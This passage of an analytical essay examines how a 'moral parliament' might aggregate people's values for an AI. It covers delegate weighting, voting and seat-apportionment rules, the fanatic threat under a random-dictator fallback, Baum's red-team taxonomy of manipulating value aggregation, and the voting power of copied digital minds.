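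The essay then replaces that delegate with five, each with a fifth of the original weight and concerned only with play in its own world. The share of time spent on games becomes 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 per cent in the five worlds. Clone independence does not apply, because the five delegates have different aims. The essay argues that having five delegates is better, since a person who wants to play a game in this world gets no satisfaction from playing in another.

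If conflicting aims justify separate delegates for two people, they might also justify separate delegates for two parts of one person. That need not make the person an arbitrary place to stop dividing, because the designer can use the parts to work out the mandate and still use the person to fix the total weight. The exponents of one person's inner delegates then add up to 1, however many there are. If every part had a weight of 1 instead, a person with two parts would have twice the power of a person with one. Twenty people with two parts each would have forty units of weight, and A would get 80 of the parliament's 120 units, or 67 per cent.

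The inner parliament is not neutral even if its total weight is fixed. A Nash bargain between a part that wants A and a part that wants B produces Bea's utility, so using it for everyone would misrepresent people like Sam, who have already decided how to trade one value for the other.

### Degrees of membership

Halpern and colleagues observe that it can be unclear which group someone belongs to. Soft clustering addresses this by giving each person a score for every group instead of a single label. Someone might score 0.5 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and a designer could use those scores to divide the person's weight between the two groups.

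In some methods, the score is the probability that a person belongs entirely to one group. Fowler and colleagues calculated such probabilities for their three types, and for about three quarters of respondents, one type had a probability above 90 per cent. If each of the twenty people in the budget example were a firm supporter of either A or B, with an even and independent chance of each, dividing each person's weight between A and B would misrepresent all of them. The total would still be about right, since the correct share for A would be within four percentage points of 70 about 96 per cent of the time.

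In a mixed-membership model, by contrast, the score measures how far someone belongs to each group. Gross and Manrique-Vallier (2012), in *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses*, applied one to 279 Americans who had responded to nineteen statements about equality, individual effort and free enterprise in 1983. The model describes a few extreme profiles and gives each person a degree of membership in each, with the degrees adding up to 1. The probability of an answer is

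P(answer) = Σₖ gₖ × Pₖ(answer)

where gₖ is the person's membership in profile k and Pₖ is the probability that a full member would give that answer. For example, a full member of the profile that Gross and Manrique-Vallier call conservative had a 64 per cent chance of agreeing that people who work hard almost always get what they want. For a full member of the liberal profile, the chance was 21 per cent. Someone halfway between would agree about 42 per cent of the time. The same figure would describe a person who draws on one outlook or the other from moment to moment and a person with a settled view in between.

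The two main profiles accounted for about 60 and 37 per cent of all answers, and most people belonged largely to one of them. A third profile, which often produced the answer "can't decide", accounted for about 2 per cent. These proportions depended on the number of profiles in the model. With two profiles, one accounted for 97 per cent of answers, and that model did best on one statistical criterion. Gross and Manrique-Vallier chose three because it was the smallest number at which the conservative and liberal profiles appeared. A parliament weighted by these proportions would be almost unanimous with two profiles but seriously divided with three.

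Members of the two main profiles also differed most clearly in their beliefs about the facts, such as whether people who fail have only themselves to blame and whether unequal chances are a big problem in America. Most members of both profiles would agree on many statements about ideals, including society's duty to ensure equal opportunity. Someone halfway between the profiles may therefore be unsure how the economy works without having any conflict of values. A delegate pursuing that person's extrapolated volition would first correct any mistaken beliefs.

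Researchers who train language models use similar combinations, but their formulas make assumptions about what a mixture is. In one version of *PAL* (2024), each user has a fixed preference point that is a weighted average of several prototypes. *LoRe* (2025) calls this an ideal point. People in such a model prefer options close to their own point, so someone halfway between two prototypes would prefer something in the middle, as Bea does. *LoRe* itself, like *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives each user a weighted sum of shared reward functions, so a user with equal weights is more like Sam. The value systems that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned are also weighted sums, so a person who wanted balance for its own sake would not fit any of their groups exactly.

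### Values that depend on one another

Gross and Manrique-Vallier acknowledge that their model treats all questions as equivalent given a person's membership. It cannot record that someone is consistently liberal on economic issues and consistently conservative on social ones. The people Fowler and colleagues found hard to place on a single scale were often like this, giving conservative answers on abortion and liberal ones on the minimum wage.

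Dividing these people's weight between blocs can cancel out views that they hold firmly. Suppose the parliament negotiates an economic budget and a cultural budget separately. Sixty people agree with bloc A on both, twenty agree with bloc B on both, and twenty agree with A on the economy and B on culture. With a delegate for each person, A's side gets 80 per cent of the economic budget and 60 per cent of the cultural one. If the designer instead divides the last twenty people's weight equally between the blocs, A's side gets 70 per cent of both, even though none of the twenty is undecided about either budget. The designer could avoid this by assigning their weight separately for each issue, to A's delegate on the economy and to B's on culture.

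Splitting can do more damage when the effect of one choice depends on another. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. If the bricks are divided between the shafts, debris washes into both and kills every animal. The decision-maker has equal credence in a view on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Saving the canaries is best on the first view and saving the giraffes is best on the second, so dividing the bricks in proportion to credence leads to the worst outcome on both views.

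A parliament can prevent this if its delegates bargain over the final outcome instead of each spending a share of the resources. If the disagreement point is the death of all the animals, the Nash product is 10 × 10 = 100 for saving the giraffes and 20 × 5 = 100 for saving the canaries. Leaving both shafts open gives 18 × 9 = 162, so the delegates choose that.

Even a joint bargain can fail if the delegates' separate mandates leave out how one value depends on another. Suppose Noor wants a hospital to open. It needs both a building and staff, and its capacity is limited by whichever is less fully funded. The designer divides Noor's weight equally between a delegate for buildings and a delegate for staff. One proposal funds 90 per cent of the building and 10 per cent of the staff, while another funds 25 per cent of each. The two delegates' combined contribution to the Nash product is √(0.9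 × 0.1) = 0.3 for the first proposal and 0.25 for the second, so Noor's weight counts in favour of a hospital running at 10 per cent of capacity over one running at 25 per cent.

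## Seats, votes and very small groups

The Nash formula calculates an outcome directly from weights and utilities. In the parliament Bostrom sketched, however, the delegates still have to vote after bargaining. A few votes can decide the result, and a group either has a seat or doesn't, so small changes to the roster can have large effects on the vote.

### Ten kinds of utilitarian

Newberry and Ord give an extreme example of how "my favourite theory", the rule of following the most probable moral theory, depends on how one counts theories. A person is 90 per cent confident in some form of utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in egoism. The person divides the 90 per cent equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, so each has a credence of 9 per cent and egoism is the favourite. Under the rule, the person should act selfishly, even if all ten versions forbid it.

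Newberry and Ord say that a moral parliament avoids this problem because its delegates can vote as individuals. They argue that the egoists lose by 90 votes to 10 whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten versions of it that agree on the choice at hand. "My favourite theory", by contrast, amounts to a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power, so somebody has to decide which delegates belong to the same party.

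The claim holds only if all the versions favour the same option. Newberry and Ord prefer Bostrom's voting rule. Under this rule, the delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. If each version of utilitarianism has a slightly different favourite, and its nine delegates vote for that favourite, egoism wins with ten votes against nine for each version. The parliament then gives the same answer as "my favourite theory".

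The same thing can happen to people. Suppose forty people out of a hundred want option X. The other sixty consider X a disaster, but they form three blocs of twenty that want slightly different alternatives, A1, A2 and A3. If each bloc votes for its favourite, X wins with 40 votes against 20, 20 and 20. If the designer had put the sixty in one bloc with a single mandate, they would have won by 60 to 40. With one delegate per person, the sixty might split their votes among as many as sixty options.

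A commenter called Harras raised an objection of this kind to Bostrom's post, and *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion from 2014, returned to it. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome. They don't know that the option with the most votes will win, so they see no point in concentrating their votes.

One possible reply is that bargaining will push similar delegates together. Newberry and Ord argue that belief in the lottery gives everyone a strong incentive to find good compromises, because even a few votes for a terrible option give it some chance of winning. But this incentive can be missing when the options are very similar, for example if each of the three blocs values its own favourite at 1, the other two alternatives at 0.99 and X at 0.

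| How the sixty vote | Expected utility of A1's supporters | Expected utility of A2's and A3's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Each bloc for its own favourite | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| All for A1 | 0.600 | 0.594 |
| All for a new compromise that each values at 0.997 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

If everyone votes for A1, its supporters gain 0.004 and the other two blocs lose 0.002 each. The gains and losses cancel out, so A1's supporters can't compensate the others and still come out ahead. Bargaining unites the three blocs only if they can find a compromise that is better for them, on average, than choosing one of their three favourites at random. Here, all three would have to value it at more than about 0.993. Otherwise they lose to X, because they act as if a lottery will decide the outcome when none is held.

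Other replies in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* change the voting rule. With approval voting, delegates can vote for every option they find acceptable, so A1, A2 and A3 could each get 60 votes. Another proposal is to hold a series of votes, eliminating the least popular option each time, while the delegates believe that each vote is the only one. When an alternative is eliminated, its supporters move to another, so after two rounds the remaining alternative beats X by 60 votes to 40.

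Another suggestion in the discussion is to vote on only two options at a time, but this can make the result depend on the order of the votes. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally probable theories. One ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament compares A with B first and then puts the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A. Pooling any two of the theories would end the cycle, but only because their shared delegate would have two thirds of the votes and could decide every vote.

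Clone independence, as defined for the Nash formula, concerns identical copies of a party. Counting votes also satisfies it, since twenty people who vote the same way cast twenty votes whether or not they share a delegate. The problem with A1, A2 and A3 comes from near-copies of an option. A designer who uses plurality voting therefore has a reason to pool similar people that does not arise in the Nash bargain.

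### Rounding to whole seats

Newberry and Ord's parliament of a hundred seats cannot exactly match credences that include fractions of a per cent. They admit that it isn't clear what a fraction of a delegate would be, and suggest using a larger parliament to turn the fractions into whole numbers. A population consists of whole people, so no rounding is needed if each person has a delegate, or if each bloc has one delegate whose vote is weighted by the bloc's size. But a designer might want only a few delegates with one vote each, perhaps because long simulated debates are expensive.

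Suppose five seats must represent blocs of 48, 28, 12 and 12 people. In exact proportion, the blocs would get 2.4, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.6 seats. The D'Hondt method, which many countries use for elections, divides each bloc's size by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and awards the seats to the five largest results. These are 48, 28, 24, 16 and 14. Three belong to the bloc of 48 and two to the bloc of 28, so the small blocs get nothing. If the small blocs merge into one bloc of 24, the five largest results are 48, 28, 24, 24 and 16, and the merged bloc gets one seat.

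Adams's method, named after the American president John Quincy Adams, gives every bloc one seat before any bloc gets a second. For each remaining seat, it divides each bloc's size by the number of seats the bloc already has, and gives the seat to the bloc with the largest result. The two small blocs get two seats in total if they stay apart, but only one if they merge.

| Method | Bloc of 48 | Bloc of 28 | Both blocs of 12 together |
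|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proportion | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| D'Hondt, small blocs apart | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| D'Hondt, small blocs merged | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adams, small blocs apart | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Adams, small blocs merged | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the delegates then divide a budget by the Nash formula, with one unit of weight per seat, merging the small blocs moves a fifth of the money. Under D'Hondt, that share moves from the bloc of 28 to the small blocs, and under Adams it moves in the opposite direction.

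In a parliament with a hundred seats for eight billion people, each seat represents 80 million people. A value system with 30 million followers would almost certainly get no seat under D'Hondt, but would get one under Adams as long as there were no more blocs than seats. If the seats were instead filled by drawing people at random, each bloc's average number of seats would be proportional to its size, however people were grouped. But in a single draw of five people from a hundred, a bloc of 12 would have about a 52 per cent chance of getting no seat.

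### Blocs that vote as a unit

Even without rounding, a bloc's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to change the result. Suppose three blocs of 49, 49 and 2 people each vote as a unit, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. No bloc can win alone, but any two can win together. Each bloc can therefore change the result exactly when the other two disagree, so all three have equal voting power. Per member, the smallest bloc has 24.5 times as much power as each of the others. But if two people moved from one large bloc to the other, the larger bloc would have 51 members and decide every vote.

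If everyone in a bloc agrees, the vote totals are the same whether members vote separately or through one delegate, but the totals can differ when members disagree. Suppose 25 people in one of the large blocs support a proposal and 24 oppose it. Both members of the small bloc support it, and all 49 members of the other large bloc oppose it. With one delegate per person, the proposal loses by 27 votes to 73. If each bloc's delegate casts all the bloc's votes for the majority view among its members, the proposal passes by 51 to 49.

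In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates would not see this power because they believe in the lottery. The delegate for the bloc of two would bargain in the belief that its votes controlled only 2 per cent of the outcome, unaware that it might have the casting vote.

A designer might find it hard to keep the delegates believing this. Newberry and Ord note that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception, whereas the designer of an imaginary one can stipulate that they don't. But a delegate that represents someone's extrapolated volition is supposed to know far more than that person does, so the designer would have to make an exception for the voting rule.

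One vote could also permanently change who is represented. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a problem that two workshops had failed to solve. If a parliament controls an AI that can build a more powerful successor, a majority might vote for a successor that represents only the majority's value systems. With blocs of 49, 49 and 2, the two-person bloc could decide which large bloc kept its seats. Another contributor suggests that belief in a lottery might encourage delegates to agree in advance not to exclude anyone, but adds that some might refuse if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents.

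### A few people who want to harm everyone else

The delegates' belief in the lottery protects small groups against majorities, but it can also give them too much power. Each delegate expects that if the talks fail, it will vote for its own favourite and the lottery will choose among the favourites. The delegates therefore bargain as if their disagreement point were what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the random dictator point, where each party's chance of getting its way completely equals its share of the weight.

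*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* presents Cederborg's argument against this fallback. In the thought experiment, each delegate represents one person, and a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. The fanatics would give up a small chance of inflicting it in return for a large chance of inflicting a lesser one. Everyone else fears even a small chance of the worst punishment more than a large chance of the lesser one. Almost all the delegates therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, which can itself be horrific if the AI can think of something much worse.

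*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* records that Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates, but such a rule might not help here. The fanatics' delegates would vote for the worst punishment even if nobody offered them anything, so they aren't inventing a threat to gain an advantage.

In a note added to Arbital's entry on CEV in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the argument and gave a numerical version of it. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. If Heaven is worth 1 and Hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth this much to everyone else:

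0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the 1 per cent can demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

In smaller groups, the harm need not be so extreme. With one sadist among five people, the lottery has negative expected value for the other four if the harm is more than four times as bad as the good outcome is good.

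The 1 per cent could demand at most the whole future, and the Nash formula might give them much less. Suppose they would value controlling the whole future as highly as creating Hell, and controlling half of it half as highly. With weights of 99 and 1, they would get 2 per cent of the future. They need at least 1 per cent to be no worse off than under the lottery, and their small weight adds only one more percentage point. The danger is greater when they want only to harm others, because nothing harmless can then satisfy them.

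This matters less in the original parliament for one person, as Cederborg (2025) explains in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. A moral theory could in principle require that another theory suffer, but it would be surprising if one person gave any credence to both. But among billions of people, some are certain to want to hurt others.

### How the roster changes the threat

Suppose one of 100 people is malicious and cares only about harming the other 99, who agree with one another about everything important. Let h be the level of harm, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. The malicious person's utility is h, and everyone else's is 1 − 101h, which falls from 1 to −100 as the harm increases.

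With one delegate per person, the malicious person has a 1 per cent chance of being the dictator in the fallback lottery, so the lottery is worth 0.01 to that person. Outcomes with harm below h = 0.01 are ineligible, because they would leave the malicious person worse off than the lottery. At h = 0.01, everyone else has a utility of −0.01, which is what the lottery is worth to them, so they will accept no more harm than this. The bargaining weights make no difference, because only one level of harm is acceptable to both sides. The harm would grow in proportion to the number of malicious people, by 0.01 for each additional one.

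Suppose that the designer sorts the other 99 people into three blocs by some minor difference, puts the malicious person in a fourth, and gives each bloc one equal delegate. The malicious person's chance of being the dictator rises to 25 per cent, and so does the level of harm. Everyone else's utility falls to −24.25. Giving the delegates bargaining weights in proportion to the size of their blocs would not help unless their chances in the lottery were also proportional.

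The designer could instead pool the malicious person with nine others and give all ten one delegate, with a 10 per cent chance in the lottery. If this delegate maximises its members' average utility, it will not choose harm, because the other nine would lose far more from it than the malicious person would gain. No delegate would then choose harm, and everyone except the malicious person would get a utility of 1.

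The threat returns if the delegate has a geometric mandate. If the delegate measures each member's gains from that member's worst outcome, its favourite level of harm is 0.1, because one of its ten members wants harm. It has a 10 per cent chance of being the dictator, so it poses the same threat as one malicious person with a separate delegate.

| Roster | Level of harm | Utility of everyone else |
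|---|---|---|
| One delegate per person | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Four blocs, one equal delegate each | 0.25 | −24.25 |
| Malicious person pooled with nine others, averaging delegate | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious person pooled with nine others, geometric delegate | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Averaging can also magnify a threat, so it is not a reliable defence. Suppose six people in a bloc of ten are malicious, and the designer scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 before averaging them. The bloc's delegate then wants the maximum harm and has a 10 per cent chance of being the dictator. With separate delegates, the six would have had only a 6 per cent chance between them.

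The wrong scale can even let one person outweigh everybody else. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an AI rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance and then adds them up. Bob likes exactly one possible outcome and considers all the others equally worthless. If there are 10²⁰ outcomes, the gap in utility between Bob's favourite and any other outcome is about 10¹⁰ after rescaling. For someone who likes half the outcomes equally and dislikes the other half equally, the gap between the two halves is 2. Bob can therefore outvote about five billion such people, whatever his favourite outcome is.

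When averaging removes malicious preferences, it removes harmless ones in the same way. In a variant of the example, the malicious person is replaced by someone who wants to spend a public budget on a monastery, while the other 99 people want to spend it on a hospital. Each person's utility is the share that goes to their preferred project, and the fallback is again a random dictator. The monastery gets 1 per cent of the budget with one delegate per person and 25 per cent with four equal blocs. If its supporter and nine others share a delegate, the monastery gets nothing with an averaging delegate and 1 per cent with a geometric one. These are the same proportions as the levels of harm in the table. The averaging delegate drops the monastery because its supporter is outnumbered, even though the monastery would hurt nobody.

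### Changing the fallback

Yudkowsky's conclusion suggests keeping separate delegates but choosing a different disagreement point. Using each party's worst available result as that point would not help, because with only two options it gives the same expected utilities as a random dictator, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proved. In the example with one malicious person, everyone else would again get −0.01 with one delegate per person and −24.25 with four equal blocs.

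Inaction by the AI works much better if it is worth 0 to everybody. The malicious person then starts with no claim to any harm and can secure some only through bargaining weight.

| Disagreement point | Utility of everyone else, one delegate per person | Utility of everyone else, four equal blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | −0.01 | −24.25 |
| Worst result for each party | −0.01 | −24.25 |
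| Inaction, worth 0 to everybody | 0.99 | 0.75 |

If the fallback is inaction, everyone else loses 1 per cent of the value of a good future to the malicious person under the per-person roster, and 25 per cent under equal blocs. The choice of roster still matters, but the loss no longer grows with how terrible Hell would be.

However, inaction might be worse for some people than for others, and a small group can then gain enormous power without wishing anyone harm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that even a theory with a credence of only 1 per cent could get its way completely if the disagreement point were far worse than losing for the rival theory but hardly any worse than losing for the theory itself. Suppose that 99 people want one option and one person wants another, and that each side values its own option at 1 and the other side's at 0. If inaction is worth −100 to the 99 and 0 to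 the one person, the Nash solution is that person's favourite.

In this example, the lone person wins outright if the fallback's value to the others is below zero by more than their combined weight divided by the lone person's weight. With one delegate per person, that value must be below −99. If the other 99 people form three blocs, and each bloc and the lone person get one delegate of equal weight, it only has to be below −3.

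Cederborg's 2025 essay considers two other repairs. The first is to let the delegates know that there is no lottery. A united majority of 51 per cent then has no reason to bargain, and can do what it likes to the other 49 per cent even if it hardly cares about the matter. The second keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for actions that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that no such actions exist in a population of billions, because anything the AI does, including doing nothing, will make things worse for someone.

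### Filtering preferences about other people

Cederborg's own remedy, first set out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, limits which preferences the AI takes into account. The AI ignores anyone's preference about Steve unless that preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of its being counted. The same rule protects everyone else. The fanatics' delegates could no longer vote to punish heretics, so the other delegates would have no reason to accept a lesser punishment.

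In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that a safe design must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts, and that an AI that simply does what a group wants can never have this feature. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else and have no views about personal autonomy. An AI that follows the group changes Dave, but one with the proposed feature leaves him alone.

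The rule depends on deciding which preferences are about a particular person. Cederborg argues that essentially any common-sense reading of it would remove the fanatics' threat, but the rule also affects less extreme preferences. A wish to see a fraudster in prison is about the fraudster, who would presumably not approve of it, so the AI might have to disregard that wish while still counting people's desire to be safe from fraud. Ordinary moral views often mix the two kinds of preference, so the rule could remove much more than fanatical hatred.

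A designer who pools people can still use the filter, but has to apply it to each person's values before combining them. Once an averaging delegate has a single ranking of outcomes, nobody can tell from it how much came from one member's wish to hurt Steve. The wish for a monastery would pass the filter because it isn't about anyone else, but the person who holds it would still need a separate delegate or a geometric mandate to get 1 per cent of the budget.

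## What each arrangement rewards people for doing

The examples so far have treated the population as fixed, but if people know how the designer will draw up the roster, some may act beforehand to improve their side's position. The table shows A's share of the budget after several such moves, starting from sixty supporters of A, thirty of B and ten of C. If a bloc's members disagree, its delegate maximises their average utility.

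| Change before the count | One delegate per person | One equal delegate per bloc | Blocs weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| Ten newcomers join A's supporters | 64% | 33% | 64% |
| Ten supporters of B switch to A | 70% | 33% | 70% |
| C's ten supporters lose their place in the count | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| A's supporters pass as two blocs | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Ten of A's supporters get into B's bloc | 60% | 50% | 75% |

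### Adding, converting and excluding people

With one delegate per person, a group gains by having more children who share its values, winning converts, or getting its opponents excluded from the count. Winning a convert helps the most, because the group gains a person and another group loses one.

Whether a group gains more from a new supporter or from excluding an opponent depends on its size. For a group of n people in a population of N, one new supporter raises its share by (N − n)/(N(N + 1)), and excluding one opponent raises it by n/(N(N − 1)). A's supporters would gain 0.4 percentage points from a birth and 0.6 from an exclusion, while C's would gain 0.9 and 0.1. A majority therefore has more reason than a minority to exclude people, and it is often better able to do so.

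A good compromise weakens these incentives. In the earlier example, a compromise was worth 0.7 to each side, so a side with forty of a hundred people would need to add more than a hundred supporters to gain anything.

### Appearing distinct

If every bloc has one equal delegate, extra supporters don't increase a group's influence unless they can form another bloc. Its members can gain by exaggerating the differences among themselves, for instance by staging a quarrel over something trivial. They can also gain by making their opponents look alike. If A's supporters persuaded the designer that B and C were one bloc, A's share of the delegates would rise from 33 to 50 per cent.

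Every group can split this way. If they all kept dividing until each bloc had one member, there would be one delegate per person, and the shares would return to 60, 30 and 10 per cent. In practice, some groups would be better organised than others, and people who answered the survey honestly would lose influence to people who coordinated their answers. A minimum bloc size would limit the splitting, but a minimum of twenty members would leave C's supporters without a bloc.

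Equal weights also reward excluding small groups. Excluding C's ten supporters raises A's share by 17 percentage points, while excluding ten of B's thirty leaves it unchanged. Square-root weights reduce this reward and the reward for splitting, but don't remove either.

### Getting onto the right side of a line

Weighting each group's delegate by the group's size removes the reward for splitting into more groups. The number of people who hold a view still matters as much as it does with one delegate per person. If each delegate's mandate is an average of the members' views, people are also rewarded for influencing how the groups are drawn.

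Suppose the designer sorts people by their answers on other subjects, and ten of A's supporters answer in a way that puts them in B's bloc. The designer then asks what each member wants from the budget, and tells the bloc's delegate to maximise 0.75b + 0.25a. Because money for A now partly satisfies this delegate, the delegate gives up more in the bargain. A gets 75 per cent of the budget, B gets 15 and C still gets 10. With a geometric mandate, the ten infiltrators would not change how the budget is split.

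If the delegates vote instead of bargaining, B's supporters could gain by including opponents in their bloc. A bloc of 30 supporters of B and 29 of A would cast all 59 of its votes for B, so B would win a majority with the support of only 30 people in 100. Politicians do the same thing when they gerrymander, drawing electoral districts to favour their own side.

### Baum's red-team analysis

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people might manipulate an AI that follows the combined values of a society. It uses red teaming, which means looking for ways to abuse a system before anyone relies on it. Baum counts an action as manipulation if it changes the combined values and gives the person who takes it a result they prefer.

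Baum distinguishes three targets of manipulation: standing (who counts), measurement (how the AI learns what each person values) and aggregation (how it combines their values). A manipulator can change the system's design, or leave the design alone and change the people it applies to.

| Target | Changing the design | Acting under a fixed design |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
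| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, because Baum treats every change to aggregation as a change of design |

One delegate per person prevents gerrymandering, since there are no group boundaries to redraw, but it prevents none of the other abuses. Size-weighted blocs with geometric mandates do equally well. Averaging the mandates instead makes gerrymandering possible again, and giving blocs equal weight rewards it even when everyone in a bloc agrees. Loaded questions can do more damage in a parliament of blocs, because the answers may determine both the groups and what their delegates want.

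If each person has a delegate, killing or forcibly assimilating members of a group reduces its representation in proportion to the number of victims. Under equal blocs, these acts don't change representation until a whole group disappears, which causes a large shift because its entire bloc is lost.

In Baum's most extreme example, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, so the second kills the first country's population to make the AI follow the survivors' values. Baum thinks laws against murder, and the number of deaths needed to make a difference, would usually discourage such plans. But a superintelligent AI might be valuable enough for a state to try anyway.

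Past killings already affect how many people hold each set of values. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nature and future generations, and that they would form a much larger part of humanity if there had been no genocide. An AI that gave equal weight to everyone alive today would therefore give those values less weight than they would have had without the genocide. Correcting for this would require estimating how many people would otherwise exist, which is difficult because imported diseases might have killed many people even if the colonists had meant no harm.

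Baum's historical cases, which also include voter suppression and forced sterilisation, show that people manipulate collective decisions when they can. We cannot infer from them how often anyone would try to manipulate an AI. Baum notes that the few existing AI systems of this kind are mainly research projects, so people have little reason to interfere.

The definition also includes actions that most people would welcome, such as teaching ethics or campaigning for women's right to vote. A designer therefore needs a way to tell good manipulation from bad. Baum argues that the designer cannot use the population's combined values for this, because manipulation changes those values. For example, killing someone does not break a rule to count every living adult, because the rule no longer covers the victim.

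Designers can cheat too. Baum points out that they could compare several defensible methods, work out which one favours them and then defend it on principle. A parliament of blocs gives them more methods to choose from. Yudkowsky said programmers would be gerrymandering if they kept trying designs until one suited them, and he would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three designs gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. By the same measure, a designer who tried sixteen ways of sorting people and kept the most convenient would have 4 bits.

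### Copying digital minds

A computer could copy a digital mind in very little time, whereas people cannot quickly produce thousands of adults who agree with them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a future in which some machines have conscious experiences and interests that matter morally. Such minds could multiply until they greatly outnumbered humans. Under ordinary democratic principles, they would then control the government, and with it taxes, benefits and property rights.

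A reader commenting on an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, warns of a more deliberate version. States and powerful companies can rewrite the minds they own, so if those minds could vote, their owners would rapidly create more of them to vote in the owners' interests. The essay's author replied that the proposal was to hand power only to wise and virtuous AIs, which presumably would not be under such control. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous minds to win people's trust and take control of the minds later. This argument about incentives offers no evidence about real digital minds. But the danger exists whenever someone can decide both how many minds there are and what they want, even if the minds aren't wicked.

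With one delegate per mind, C's ten supporters would need eighty copies to win half the budget and eight hundred to win 90 per cent. Size-weighted blocs would give the same result. Clone independence doesn't prevent this, because each copy adds a full unit of weight instead of sharing the original's. Under equal blocs, identical copies wouldn't increase C's share, but a manufacturer could design minds that differed just enough to form new blocs.

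In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They had earlier mentioned reproduction quotas and deposits to cover the needs of offspring as examples of what human societies might do if people could have a baby every few minutes.

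### Fixing the electorate at a date

A designer could also count only people alive on a certain date. CEV works this way at first, although Yudkowsky would let the majority decide later whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees. Digital minds could join in the same way, without voting on their own admission.

Arbital's entry on CEV defends counting all living humans because the group is simple and people could agree on it, since it includes everyone in the current political process. A reader replies beneath the entry that this choice isn't obvious, using the examples of Dennis, who is old-fashioned and wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children and wants to count future generations. The reader also points out that giving everyone alive equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project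 needs.

A fixed date removes the reward for later births and copies, but if the designer announced it in advance, people would have a reason to multiply before it arrived. A date in the past avoids this. The designer must also decide what happens when someone on the list dies. If the AI drops that person's delegate, people can still gain influence by killing opponents. If it keeps the delegate, the attack in Baum's example achieves nothing, provided the AI already knows what the victims valued. A fixed date also leaves people born after it without delegates, however long the AI's decisions affect them.

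### Making copies share a vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who made duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among digital copies of human minds, describes a similar rule under which every copy gets a share of the original's vote, so the total never changes. If copies start with the original's opinions, the balance of power changes only when somebody changes their mind.

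Another suggestion in the discussion is to deny copies a vote until they have developed differently, much as children cannot vote until they are eighteen. This would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging afterwards. But a manufacturer could design copies that never diverged, and competition for votes would favour those designs.

A rule that makes copies share one vote depends on their ancestry, not their values, even though new copies think alike. The designer therefore never has to decide how similar two minds are. Two strangers with identical values keep a full vote each, while a copy that comes to disagree with its original keeps its fraction of a vote and can use it differently. Suppose that one supporter of C makes nine copies and all ten share one vote. If four of them later switch to A, then A gains 0.4 of a vote and C loses 0.4.

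*Ideas wanted* also contains a proposal to pool by content. Everyone would contribute memories to a composite representative, and the designer would remove duplicates. A person who made a thousand copies of themselves would gain no influence, because the copies would have the same memories. However, two strangers with similar experiences would also lose influence, which would not happen under the sharing rule.

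Making copies share a vote may or may not depart from equal treatment, depending on whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Shulman and Bostrom leave this open. If the copies are all the same person, ten copies sharing one vote have one vote per person. If each is a new person, sharing a vote gives some people less power because of how they came to exist. Bostrom and Shulman propose that a being's origin should not affect its moral status, but they allow that practical reasons might justify limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

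A manufacturer could also get around the sharing rule by building new minds with the desired values instead of copying an existing voter, because new minds would have no original whose vote they could share. The parliament's designer might make them share their manufacturer's vote, or refuse them a vote until existing voters admit them. Pooling them by value would limit their power only if the designer also capped their bloc's weight, and the cap would apply to any humans in the bloc.

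### What extrapolation can prevent

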